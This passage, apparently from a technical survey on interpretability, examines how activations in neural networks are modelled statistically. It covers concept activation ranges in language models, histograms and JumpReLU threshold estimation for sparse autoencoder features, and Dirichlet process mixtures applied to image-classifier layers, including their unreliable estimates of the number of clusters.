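Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their measurements vary widely between models. In the fine-tuned BERT, 86% of concept pairs in DBPedia-14 overlap by less than a quarter. In Llama, only 27% do, and in the Emotions data 76% of Llama's pairs overlap by more than half. This fits the erasure results, in which erasing one concept affected others much more in Llama than in the two fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains a model to separate these classes, so some of the clean separation in BERT and GPT-2 probably comes from the fine-tuning.

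The recording position also favours separation. In GPT-2 and Llama, Haider and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, where the model is about to output the class name, so the ranges may reflect the answer "sports" as much as the subject of sport.

Concepts overlap more in earlier layers. Plots for GPT-2 on AG-News show roughly Gaussian distributions in all 12 layers, but they largely overlap until about layer 5 or 6. When Haider and colleagues applied ranges to 20% of the neurons on the Emotions data, the edit in layer 3 lowered the target emotion's score by 51 points on average and the other emotions' scores by 56. In layer 12, the target's score fell by 57 points and the others' by 4.5. Zeroing whole neurons in layer 12 lowered the others' scores by only 6 points, so the ranges made little difference with this few neurons.

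### Dependence on labels

Both methods can describe only labelled concepts, and the result depends on the set of labels. A range for business news in a dataset with four topics might also include activations from legal contracts or recipes, which the dataset doesn't cover. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia rises even with ranges, so some activations on unrelated text fall inside them.

Haider and colleagues looked at individual texts to check what an activation range contains. For one Llama neuron, texts near the mean of the science and technology range were about microprocessors. Texts near its upper edge leaned towards business, such as prices for wireless internet, and texts near its lower edge mixed in sport or world news. A language model identified these themes, but the check was not blind, because the model's prompt included the class labels and each text's position in the range.

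Rare concepts are also hard to model. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues could not include the Spanish future tense because their data contained too few examples of it. To find structure that nobody has labelled, researchers need models that divide the activations into regions without using labels, such as mixtures of factor analysers.

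## Activation histograms and kernel estimates for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders also find structure without labels, but they describe an activation vector by the directions it contains rather than the region it lies in. Each direction, or feature, has an activation on every input, and researchers use the histogram of those activations to judge what the feature responds to. One type of autoencoder uses a kernel density estimate during training to help set the level at which each feature switches on.

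### From an activation vector to features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes the feature activations f and a reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e·(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f(x) + b_d.

The columns of W_d are the dictionary directions, each of length 1, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training minimises

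‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The second term, the L1 penalty, favours small activations. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer.

### A mass at zero and a density for the rest

As with ReLU neurons, we can model a feature's zeros separately. Let q be the probability that the feature is non-zero, and g the density of its positive values, which are typically skewed, with many small values and a long tail:

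P(f = 0) = 1 − q

P(a < f < b) = q · ∫ₐᵇ g(t) dt, for 0 < a < b.

The two parts can be fitted separately. If N₀ activations are zero and N₊ are positive, the log-likelihood is

N₀·log(1 − q) + N₊·log q + Σ log g(fᵢ),

where the sum runs over the positive activations. The first two terms contain only q, and N₊/N maximises them. The last contains only g, so any estimator for continuous data will do for the positive values, provided it copes with their left edge.

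Here q is the activation frequency. Suppose a feature is non-zero on 1,000 of a million tokens, and its positive values follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, so that g(t) = ½·e^(−t/2). Then q is 0.001, and the density at 1 is 0.303. About 1,000 × 0.303 × 0.2 ≈ 61 of the million tokens have an activation between 0.9 and 1.1. If we divide every activation by 100, q is still 0.001, but the density at the corresponding point, 0.01, is 30.3, because density, unlike frequency, depends on the units of activation.

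Summary statistics over all tokens combine the zeros with the positive values. The positive values in this example have a kurtosis of 9, but including the zeros raises it to about 6,000. For any rare feature with exponentially distributed positive values, the overall kurtosis is roughly 6/q, where q is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active, so it mainly measures how rare the feature is.

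Bricken and colleagues call a feature's activation frequency its "feature density". They monitor training by plotting a histogram of these densities on a logarithmic scale, with one entry per feature. For one dictionary, the histogram has modes near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Almost all the features they examined in the upper group were interpretable, but almost none were in the lower group, and they consider the lower group an artefact of training. Each mode is a group of features, so the histogram doesn't show whether any single feature's activations have two modes.

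Features that rarely fire provide few activations for estimating g. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, around 10% of the features fired fewer than 200 times. An autoencoder with 131,000 features had fewer rarely active features when the text more closely resembled its training data.

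### Reading the histogram of an Arabic feature

To test what a feature responds to, Bricken and colleagues split its histogram by whether the text fits the proposed concept. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script. They gave each token a score,

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)),

which estimates how much more probable the string s is in Arabic script than in the corpus as a whole. They then coloured the bars of the histogram by this score.

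Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature is active. It makes up 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5.

These shares are responsibilities, as in a Gaussian mixture, with labels taken from the score. Among the feature's non-zero activations, the odds of Arabic are 81 to 19 overall and 1 to 3 in the lowest range. A non-Arabic token that activates the feature is therefore about 13 times as likely as an Arabic one to give a value in that range. An Arabic token that activates the feature is about 11 times as likely as a non-Arabic one to give a value above 5.

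Some of the apparent errors at low activations come from the score. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences and scored text by whether it consisted of the letters A, C, G and T. Many weak activations were on text that failed this test. When they looked at examples where the feature and the score disagreed, all but two were DNA, often with spaces between groups of letters.

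A histogram of positive values also leaves out the cases where the feature should have fired but did not. The Arabic feature stayed at zero on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic feature fired there instead. To include such misses, Bricken and colleagues measured the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score over 40 million tokens, including zeros, which was 0.74.

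### Why the top examples mislead

Almost all of this feature's activations above 5 fall on Arabic text, but three quarters of its weakest activations fall on other text. Looking only at the strongest activations would therefore make it seem a nearly perfect Arabic detector. Bricken and colleagues point out that top examples can also hide the other meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

They therefore divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. One researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Text from higher intervals fitted the proposed interpretation better than text from lower ones.

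Sampling the intervals equally still gives weak activations less weight than they have in the data. If the positive activations are exponentially distributed and the maximum is ten times their mean, the lowest interval contains 60% of them but supplies 9% of the sample. Bricken and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the examples in their automated scoring, in which a language model predicts activations from a written explanation.

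*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) addresses the same problem by also reporting a score based only on random examples. It notes that mixing top and random examples makes prediction relatively easy, because the top examples usually have large activations and the random examples have small ones.

How much the weak activations matter depends on the purpose. In the exponential example with mean 2, values below 1 make up 39% of the positive activations but only 9% of their total. Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic feature's histogram by activation and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. This weighting is reasonable in their one-layer model because a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. They have no equally firm argument for using it in deeper models.

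One possible cause of the weak activations is that the learned direction is slightly wrong. If it has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated concept, that concept adds 1 to the feature's input when present at a strength of 10.

### Features that fire very often

Some features fire often. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and found that fewer than 0.06% of the features, or at most 79, fired on more than 10% of tokens. If 79 features each fired on a tenth of tokens, they would account for about 8 of the active features per token, out of an average total of fewer than 100. The frequent features also tended to be less interpretable.

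Researchers have disagreed about whether features that fire often are mistakes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that some come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and conjectured that these pairs result from failed optimisation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether frequent features come from the autoencoder's training or from the network itself. They took the features that fired on more than 10% of tokens in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions these features span from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer frequent features than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect.

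The frequent features therefore depend on a particular part of the residual stream, but this does not show that each of them represents one thing. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of these features, and they acknowledge that some may be noisy sums of rarer ones.

Opposite pairs also change how one should read a histogram. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a close opposite. Since a feature cannot be negative, an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity z that takes both signs:

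f₁ = ReLU(z), f₂ = ReLU(−z).

If z is a standard Gaussian, each feature is zero half the time, and its positive values follow half of a bell curve. A histogram of f₁ − f₂ shows that the underlying quantity is Gaussian with a single peak at zero, but the separate histograms of f₁ and f₂ do not.

Splitting by a fixed concept can also fail for these features. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs whose meaning seemed to change with the text. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from press conferences. They steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which member of the pair each output resembled. For the 11 pairs that steering affected most, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when given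 examples from other passages. Pooling a feature's activations over a corpus would mix these meanings in one histogram.

Massive activations, the extreme values on a few coordinates and tokens, can affect features too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders while routing the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, around them. It then tested whether a written explanation of a feature could distinguish text that activates it from text that doesn't. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, the routing raised the AUC from 0.551, barely better than guessing, to 0.732. When the two language models that wrote and tested the explanations swapped roles, the AUC rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Scores improved under both arrangements in five of the eight models studied. But the routing made little difference to how useful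 the features were for classifying text. Classifiers given 20 features from either kind of autoencoder differed by less than one percentage point in average accuracy on four tasks.

### Cutting off the weak activations

Discarding weak activations makes features easier to explain but leaves fewer of them. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only activations above a threshold and drops any feature with fewer than four remaining contexts. At a threshold of 15, two standard types of autoencoder each had more than 1,000 interpretable features, while a crosscoder, which combines activations from several layers, had about 200. The paper notes that using the same threshold may not give a fair comparison, because the crosscoder's activations are on a different scale. Setting the threshold at a percentile of each feature's positive values would avoid this problem.

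The autoencoder's design can also remove weak activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so whether it keeps a given value depends on the other features' activations. According to *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), TopK autoencoders with k = 128 tend to be less interpretable than those with k = 32. This would fit with weak activations being hard to explain, but the autoencoders for each k were trained separately and may have learned different features.

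A peak in the histogram can have a clear meaning even when the rest does not. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a GPT-2 feature for the first token of a text. The feature's most common activation lies between 14.6 and 14.8. It fires on about 30% of tokens, and most activations in a random sample look unrelated to first tokens.

### A threshold that needs a density

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each feature its own threshold θ. Their JumpReLU function leaves a pre-activation z (the encoder's output before the nonlinearity) unchanged if it is above θ and sets it to zero otherwise. They designed it for pre-activations that are high when a concept is present and low, but sometimes positive, when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU keeps the low positive values. Lowering the encoder's offset would remove them but would also shrink the high values.

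They also replaced the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, with an L0 penalty of λ for every active feature. But the loss on any one input doesn't change as the threshold θ moves, except for a jump when θ crosses that input's pre-activation. Its gradient with respect to θ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold.

The average over all inputs does change smoothly. If p is the density of a feature's pre-activations, the probability that the feature is active is

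P(z > θ) = ∫ from θ to ∞ of p(t) dt.

The probability that a feature is active has derivative −p(θ) with respect to its threshold θ, where p is the density of the feature's pre-activation. Raising the threshold by a small δ switches the feature off on inputs whose pre-activations lie between θ and θ + δ, which make up about p(θ)·δ of all inputs. The expected number of active features is the sum of these probabilities over all features, so it changes at the same rate.

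Switching a feature off also changes the reconstruction. Let r be the reconstruction error x − x̂ with the feature on, and d the feature's direction. For an input exactly at the threshold, switching it off removes θ·d from the reconstruction and changes the squared error by

C = ‖r + θd‖² − ‖r‖² = 2θ·(d·r) + θ²‖d‖².

It also saves the penalty λ. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(average of C over inputs at the threshold − λ) · p(θ).

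The threshold stops moving where the average increase in error equals λ, or where there are no pre-activations.

### Estimating the density during training

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this derivative from each batch of data with a kernel density estimate at the single point θ. Their kernel is a rectangle, so they count the pre-activations in a window of width ε centred on θ. If 4 of 1,000 pre-activations fall in a window of width 0.02, the estimate is

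p̂(θ) = 4 / (1,000 × 0.02) = 0.2.

Raising the threshold by 0.01 would therefore make the feature active on about 2 fewer inputs in every 1,000.

The derivative of the whole loss is estimated by giving each value in the window a weight of C − λ instead of 1. Suppose λ = 1 and the four inputs have C = 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The weights add up to −1.6, and dividing by 1,000 × 0.02 gives −0.08. The loss falls as θ rises, so gradient descent raises the threshold. In practice, C is computed from the current reconstruction as 2θ·d·(x − x̂). This leaves out the θ² term for inputs just above the threshold and counts it twice for inputs just below, so the errors roughly cancel if the window has equally many of each.

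They implement this by replacing the step function's derivative during training with the kernel divided by ε. Machine-learning researchers call this a straight-through estimator and usually justify it empirically. Here, averaging the replacement derivative over a batch gives exactly the kernel estimate.

The width ε is the bandwidth. For a rectangular kernel and a smooth density, the bias is about ε²·p″(θ)/24, where p″ is the second derivative, and the variance is about p(θ)/(Nε). The table applies these formulas to 1,000 values and a true density of 0.2.

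| Width ε | Expected values in the window | Standard error of p̂ | Bias relative to ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.20 | 1/16 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 16 | 0.05 | 16 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1, tried several window widths, and chose 0.001. With their batches of 4,096 tokens, the window contains about 4.1·p(θ) values on average. A density of 10, which is plausible on this scale, gives 41 values and a standard error of 16%. At a density of 0.2, 44% of batches would have no values in the window and so provide no gradient for that threshold. The relative error is therefore largest in a valley between two modes, where a threshold would best separate them. Training ran for 8 billion tokens, or about 2 million batches, so much of the noise can average out.

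Rectangular, triangular and Gaussian kernels gave similar results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the bandwidth by trial and error, and they suspect that established methods could work better.

If the threshold θ is below ε/2, the window extends below zero. They set negative pre-activations to zero first so that these cannot affect the gradient, but the window includes zero. By their formula, every negative pre-activation would then affect the gradient, even those that were far outside the window before. When θ is tiny, the penalty λ usually outweighs the change in error, so this would probably push the threshold back up and may do no harm in practice.

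At the same number of active features, the resulting autoencoders reconstructed Gemma's activations better than Gated autoencoders, an earlier type, and as well as or slightly better than TopK autoencoders. Five raters found features from all three types similarly interpretable. These comparisons test the whole method, not the accuracy of its density estimates. The method estimates a feature's density at only one point, which moves during training, so it never produces a density curve.

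### Why reconstruction error is not a density

An autoencoder reconstructs some vectors better than others, so it is tempting to treat a low error as a high probability. One could try to define

p(x) = exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²) / Z,

where Z is the integral of the numerator over all possible x. Training doesn't compute Z, and Z may be infinite. Take a one-dimensional x and an autoencoder with two opposite features, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). It reconstructs every number perfectly, so the numerator is 1 everywhere and x = 1,000 scores as high as x = 0.

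Adding the L1 penalty to the error makes the integral finite in this example, because the penalty grows with |x|. An L0 penalty leaves it infinite, because exactly one feature is active for every nonzero x. Without knowing Z, one can't calculate a held-out log-likelihood to compare with that of a Gaussian mixture or a mixture of factor analysers.

### Sparse coding as a generative model

Sparse coding, the older method that sparse autoencoders approximate, does have a probabilistic reading. It assumes that nature draws the feature strengths first and then produces the activation vector from them:

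x = b + W·f + noise.

The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and the strengths are independent exponential variables with density β·e^(−βf). The negative log of the joint density, multiplied by 2σ², is then

‖x − b − W·f‖² + 2σ²β·Σᵢ fᵢ + constant.

With λ = 2σ²β, this is the loss of an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. For a fixed dictionary, minimising it over f gives the most probable strengths for the observed x. The density of x itself requires an integral over all possible strengths,

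p(x) = ∫ p(x | f)·p(f) df,

which for the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 4,096 dimensions. Their autoencoder doesn't calculate this integral, and it doesn't find the most probable strengths exactly either. They describe the encoder as a linear approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms.

The exponential prior also contradicts the histograms. An exponential variable is exactly zero with probability 0, so the model predicts that every feature is active on every input. The zeros appear only because the most probable strength is often zero. A prior that matches the histograms would combine a mass of 1 − q at zero with a density g for positive strengths. If g is flat between 0 and R, each active feature then adds a fixed amount to the loss,

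λ = 2σ²·log(R·(1 − q)/q),

which is an L0 penalty. With R = 10, λ is 9σ² for a feature that fires on a tenth of inputs and 37σ² for one that fires once in 10 million. Using a single λ for all features therefore assumes that they are equally common, if they share the same R and σ. The formula also depends on the units of f, because it compares a probability at zero with a density elsewhere.

Both priors also assume that features are independent, but in the trained autoencoders they are not. For base64, a way of writing data as text, Bricken and colleagues found one feature that fires mainly on letters and another that fires mainly on digits. In the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues describe, one feature is normally zero when the other is active. If we drew each feature independently from its own histogram, we would often get both members of a frequently active pair at once, and their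 contributions to the activation vector would largely cancel.

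## Dirichlet process mixtures for image-network layers

A mixture model can separate features that never occur together, because it draws the whole activation vector from a single component. But researchers have to choose the number of components. Stano and colleagues chose two after looking at histograms of single neurons, a method that doesn't extend to a layer with hundreds of coordinates. A Dirichlet process mixture is a Bayesian alternative with infinitely many components. The prior and the data together determine how many of them account for the observed activations.

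### Breaking a stick

The weights of infinitely many components must still add up to 1. The stick-breaking construction ensures this by dividing a stick of length 1:

1. Break off a random fraction B₁ of the stick. Its length is the first weight, π₁ = B₁.
2. Break off a random fraction B₂ of the remainder, which gives π₂ = B₂ · (1 − B₁).
3. Continue in the same way, so that πₖ = Bₖ · (1 − B₁) · … · (1 − Bₖ₋₁).

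Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution with mean 1/(1 + α), where α is the concentration parameter. If α is 1, the weights average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If α is 0.1, the first component's average weight is 91%, and if α is 10, it is 9%.

In the full model, each component also has parameters drawn from a prior H. For a Gaussian component, these are a mean and a covariance matrix. Each data point is then assigned to component k with probability πₖ and drawn from that component's density. Miller and Harrison (2015) write out the model in this form in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* and distinguish components from clusters, which are groups of data points assigned to the same component. The model always has infinitely many components, but N data points form at most N clusters.

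### The expected number of clusters

Suppose the data points arrive one at a time. The i-th point starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1). Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size. The expected number of clusters before seeing any values is therefore

1 + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + N − 1) ≈ α · ln(1 + N/α).

For α = 1 and N = 10,000, the approximation gives 9.2 and the exact sum is 9.8.

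| α | N = 165 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 29 | 70 | 116 |

The expected number of clusters grows slowly with N. Under the prior, a new point is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, which tends to produce a few large clusters and many tiny ones. The data can outweigh the prior, so a fitted model may have far more clusters than the table shows.

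### The prior on means and covariances

The usual choice of H for full covariance matrices is the Gaussian–inverse-Wishart distribution, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use in their probe. This distribution prevents a component from collapsing onto a ReLU neuron's zeros.

The prior on the means also affects the number of clusters. A point joins an existing cluster with a probability proportional to

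(size of the cluster) × (density of the point, given the cluster's other members),

and starts a new one with a probability proportional to

α × (density of the point, averaged over the prior H).

Suppose α is 1, all components have variance 1, and a neuron has one cluster of 99 activations that average 0. The next activation is 4. If the prior on means is a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation 3, the new activation starts its own cluster with probability 0.80. If that standard deviation is 100, the probability falls to 0.22, because the wider prior gives less density to means near 4. A researcher who widens this prior to assume less therefore makes new clusters less likely.

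### Gibbs sampling and variational inference

Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability, based on the prior and the data, for every way of dividing the data into clusters. Even ten points can be divided in 115,975 ways, so researchers need to approximate the posterior.

Gibbs sampling reassigns the data points to clusters one at a time. It removes a point from its cluster, computes the probabilities described in the previous section for each remaining cluster and for a new one, and assigns the point at random according to those probabilities. After many sweeps through the data, the successive clusterings behave like samples from the posterior. The share of samples with three clusters, for example, estimates the posterior probability that there are three clusters. Ishwaran and James present two general samplers for models of this kind in *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors*.

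Variational inference replaces random sampling with optimisation. Blei and Jordan (2006), in *Variational inference for Dirichlet process mixtures*, cut the stick after a fixed number of pieces T and look for the best approximation to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. Their algorithm alternates between two steps, much like EM:

1. Compute the responsibility of each of the T components for each data point.
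2. Update the distribution of each stick fraction and of each component's parameters. If Nₖ is the sum of component k's responsibilities, the fraction Bₖ now follows Beta(1 + Nₖ, α + Nₖ₊₁ + … + N_T).

Each round raises a lower bound on the log probability of the data until the algorithm converges. T is only an upper limit on the number of components used, because some can end up with almost no responsibility for any point.

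In either method, a pass through the data takes about as much arithmetic as an EM iteration with the same number of components. With 50 components, that is about 160 million operations for 50,176 points with 64 coordinates and diagonal covariances, and about 840 trillion for a million tokens with 4,096 coordinates and full covariances.

Gibbs sampling and variational inference differ mainly in how many passes they need and how well they run in parallel. A basic Gibbs sampler has to reassign points one at a time, because each reassignment changes the clusters for the next point, and it may need thousands of passes. Variational inference updates all points at once and often converges within tens or hundreds of passes. However, its answer depends on the starting values and stays approximate however long it runs, whereas a Gibbs sampler approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

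### Colouring the layers of VGG

Malmgren-Hansen, Nielsen and Engholm (2017), in *Analyzing Learned Convnet Features with Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Models*, used variational inference on a 16-layer version of VGG, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ran it on 165 microscope images of stained gland tissue, which are very different from those photographs, to see how far its features carry over to new kinds of images.

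The second layer of VGG outputs 64 feature maps of 224 × 224 pixels, or 3.2 million numbers per image. The researchers clustered pixel positions rather than whole images. Each position is a data point with 64 coordinates, one from each map, so a single image supplies 50,176 points. They rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 10, allowed at most 50 components, and chose α = 0.2 after some experiments.

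They then coloured each pixel according to its cluster. The resulting map has the same layout as the image and is easier to read than 64 separate feature maps. In deeper layers, there were fewer clusters, and the coloured areas covered larger parts of the image. In layer 10, the clusters outside the background seemed to mark the positions of cells.

Layer 14 is fully connected, so its output has no pixel positions, and each image supplies only one point. Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues clustered all 165 images together. With α = 0.1, they found seven clusters:

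- One large cluster was 74.4% benign tissue, and another was 92.9% malignant.
- Three clusters contained a single benign image each.
- One contained two benign images from the same patient, and one contained four malignant images from another patient.

With α = 0.2, the first cluster, of 27 images, became entirely benign, but only 64% of the images in the second were malignant. They conclude that a large part of the network generalises to the new images.

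The clusters clearly contain some information about the tissue, but the two that come from single patients suggest that the network also responds to the patient or the staining. The number of clusters is harder to interpret. The prior alone gives an expected 1.6 clusters for 165 images at α = 0.1, so the additional clusters reflect the data. But the division into benign and malignant changed considerably when α changed from 0.1 to 0.2, and there is no criterion for choosing between the two results.

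The number of clusters may fall in deeper layers simply because there are fewer points to cluster. VGG's feature maps shrink with depth, so one image supplies 50,176 points in the first layer but only 784 (28 × 28) in layer 10. Fewer points usually support fewer clusters, whatever the layer represents. Clustering the same number of points from each layer would remove this difference, although the number of coordinates per point would still rise from 64 to 512.

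Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues did not test whether the Gaussians fit the activations, whether another random start gives the same clusters, or whether an ordinary mixture would do as well. They also did not cluster the original pixel colours for comparison. Haematoxylin, one of the dyes in these images, turns cell nuclei blue or purple, so colour alone might reveal where the cells are. Nor did they change the activations to see whether the clusters matter to the network's output. They say they did not aim to build a good cell detector.

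The paper used the DPGMM class of scikit-learn, a Python library. The library's developers later deprecated this class with a note that it "is not working correctly" and recommended a replacement, which adds some doubt about the paper's results. The paper gives no version number, so it is unclear whether the fault affected them. It also doesn't state the shape of the covariances. The documentation of an early version, scikit-learn's *sklearn.mixture.DPGMM*, lists diagonal covariances and only 10 iterations as the defaults.

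### Dictionaries of fixed size

In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021), Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues also fitted mixtures to whole layers of image classifiers, but they chose the number of components themselves. They called each cluster a "visual word" and connected the words of one layer to those of the next to show how a network arrives at a class.

For convolutional networks, they treated each position as a data point, as Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues did. In VGG-16 they modelled four layers with 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 words, as many as the GPU's memory allowed. To explain a word s in a higher layer, they looked at the part of the lower layer that feeds into it and scored each lower word t by

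(number of times t occurs there) × log(P(t | s) / P(t)).

P(t | s) is the share of positions beneath s that carry the word t, and P(t) is the share overall. A word that occurs 20 times beneath s and is three times as common there as overall scores 20 · ln 3 ≈ 22. A word that occurs 60 times but is only 10% more common there scores about 6. To build the explanation, the method keeps the highest-scoring words and repeats the procedure one layer down.

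For the class "pineapple", the top words in VGG-16 included one for grassy heads and one for pineapple bodies, and the graph linked the grassy-heads word back to words for vegetation and green texture. When the network misclassified a pineapple as a swing, the graph led back to words for vertical ropes and isolated vertical lines. The researchers named the words themselves and did not edit the activations to test whether removing the rope word would correct the error.

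Konforti and colleagues handle ReLU zeros properly in one of their two models. For networks made only of fully connected layers, they assume that each component k generates a hidden Gaussian value y for each neuron, and that the activation is max(y, 0). The probability of a zero and the density of a positive activation x are then

P(x = 0 | k) = Φ(−μₖ/σₖ), p(x | k) = N(x | μₖ, σₖ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With μₖ = −1 and σₖ = 1, for instance, 84% of the activations are zero. Zeros cannot make the likelihood infinite, because each contributes a probability of at most 1. A hidden Markov model, in which the cluster in one layer sets the probabilities of the clusters in the next, links the layers. It had 40 clusters per layer.

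The convolutional model drops this treatment of zeros and uses ordinary Gaussians, because exact inference with a hidden variable at every position would take too much computation. Konforti and colleagues compared two ways of training the mixtures, one that maximises the likelihood of the activations and one that helps a linear classifier predict the image's class from the counts of visual words. The second gave lower classification errors, so they used it for all the published graphs. The Gaussians in these graphs therefore sort activations into groups useful for classification, and their density may fit the activations poorly.

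One practical way to choose the number of words is to test how many help with a particular task, which does not require assuming that the layer has a true number of clusters. In their experiments on a small network trained on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, larger dictionaries improved the linear classifier in every modelled layer except the last, where using more than 50 words did not help further.

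### A mixture of regressions

A method with a similar name models something else. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, used a Dirichlet process mixture to approximate a network's output y as a function of its input x:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ πⱼ · N(y | x·βⱼ, σⱼ²).

Each component is a linear regression whose coefficients βⱼ indicate which input pixels raise or lower the output. Guo and colleagues truncated the stick-breaking construction and fitted the model with Gibbs sampling and Metropolis–Hastings. They tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing by erasing the pixels it ranked as important. The mixture doesn't use hidden-layer activations, so its components describe groups of inputs that the network treats in roughly the same linear way. Two networks with the same outputs but different activations would therefore get the same explanation.

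### Why the number of clusters can be wrong

Researchers often choose a Dirichlet process mixture because it seems to learn the number of clusters from the data. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, showed that it can fail at this even when the data come from one standard Gaussian and the mixture's components are Gaussians with the correct variance. As the sample grows, the posterior probability that there is one cluster approaches 0 instead of 1.

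There are N ways to divide the data into one point and the rest. With α = 1, each has 1/(N − 1) of the single cluster's prior probability, so together they have about the same prior probability as the single cluster. When the sample mean is near zero, setting a point apart lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most about √2. The odds of two clusters against one are therefore at least about 0.7, which keeps the probability of one cluster below about 0.59 for any large N. (Miller and Harrison use a looser bound of 0.74 at this step.) Divisions that set two, three or more points apart add further terms, whose sum grows without limit.

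The estimated density still converges to the true density, because the surplus clusters hold very few points. The error matters little if we only want to know how unusual an activation is, but it does matter if we report the number of clusters as a property of the layer.

A second problem is that real activations don't come from Gaussian clusters. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) illustrates this problem with data from two skewed groups. A Gaussian mixture with a prior on the number of components uses more and more of them as the sample grows, and the many small components hide the two groups.

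Suppose a neuron's activations follow a logistic distribution. The best single Gaussian has an average log density about 0.0144 lower than the true distribution. A second Gaussian can recover most of this gap, but it adds three parameters, for which the Bayesian information criterion applies a penalty of (3/2) · ln N, where N is the number of activations. If the second Gaussian recovered all of the gap, the gain in log-likelihood would exceed the penalty from about 700 activations. With a million, the gain would be about 14,400 and the penalty 21. A mixture would therefore split this single-peaked neuron into several components in any dataset of the size that interpretability researchers use.

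### Repairing the number of clusters

Miller and Harrison recommend a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, K. The model draws K, for example from a Poisson distribution, and then draws the K weights. It tends to produce clusters whose sizes are of similar orders of magnitude, so it has fewer tiny clusters than a Dirichlet process mixture. Under general conditions, the posterior on K converges to the true number of components. Samplers for Dirichlet process mixtures work on this model with small changes.

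This guarantee requires components of exactly the right shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of each finite number of components goes to 0 as the amount of data grows, so the estimated number keeps rising. If the researcher sets an upper limit, the posterior usually concentrates on that limit. In two sets of gene-expression data, Cai and colleagues found that the posterior was narrow at each sample size but shifted to a larger number each time the sample grew.

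Another remedy keeps the Dirichlet process but treats α as unknown. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a prior on α can restore convergence to the true number of clusters, because α then shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. The general proof covers components of bounded width, such as uniform distributions, when the true clusters don't overlap. For Gaussian components, convergence is proved only when all the data have the same value, as with a neuron that is always zero. Even in that case, the number of clusters doesn't converge to one if α is fixed.

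One can also correct the number of components after fitting. Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019), in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, propose the Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm, which merges components with similar parameters and discards those with very small weights. It recovers the true number as N grows if the components have the right shape. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the procedure to several related priors.

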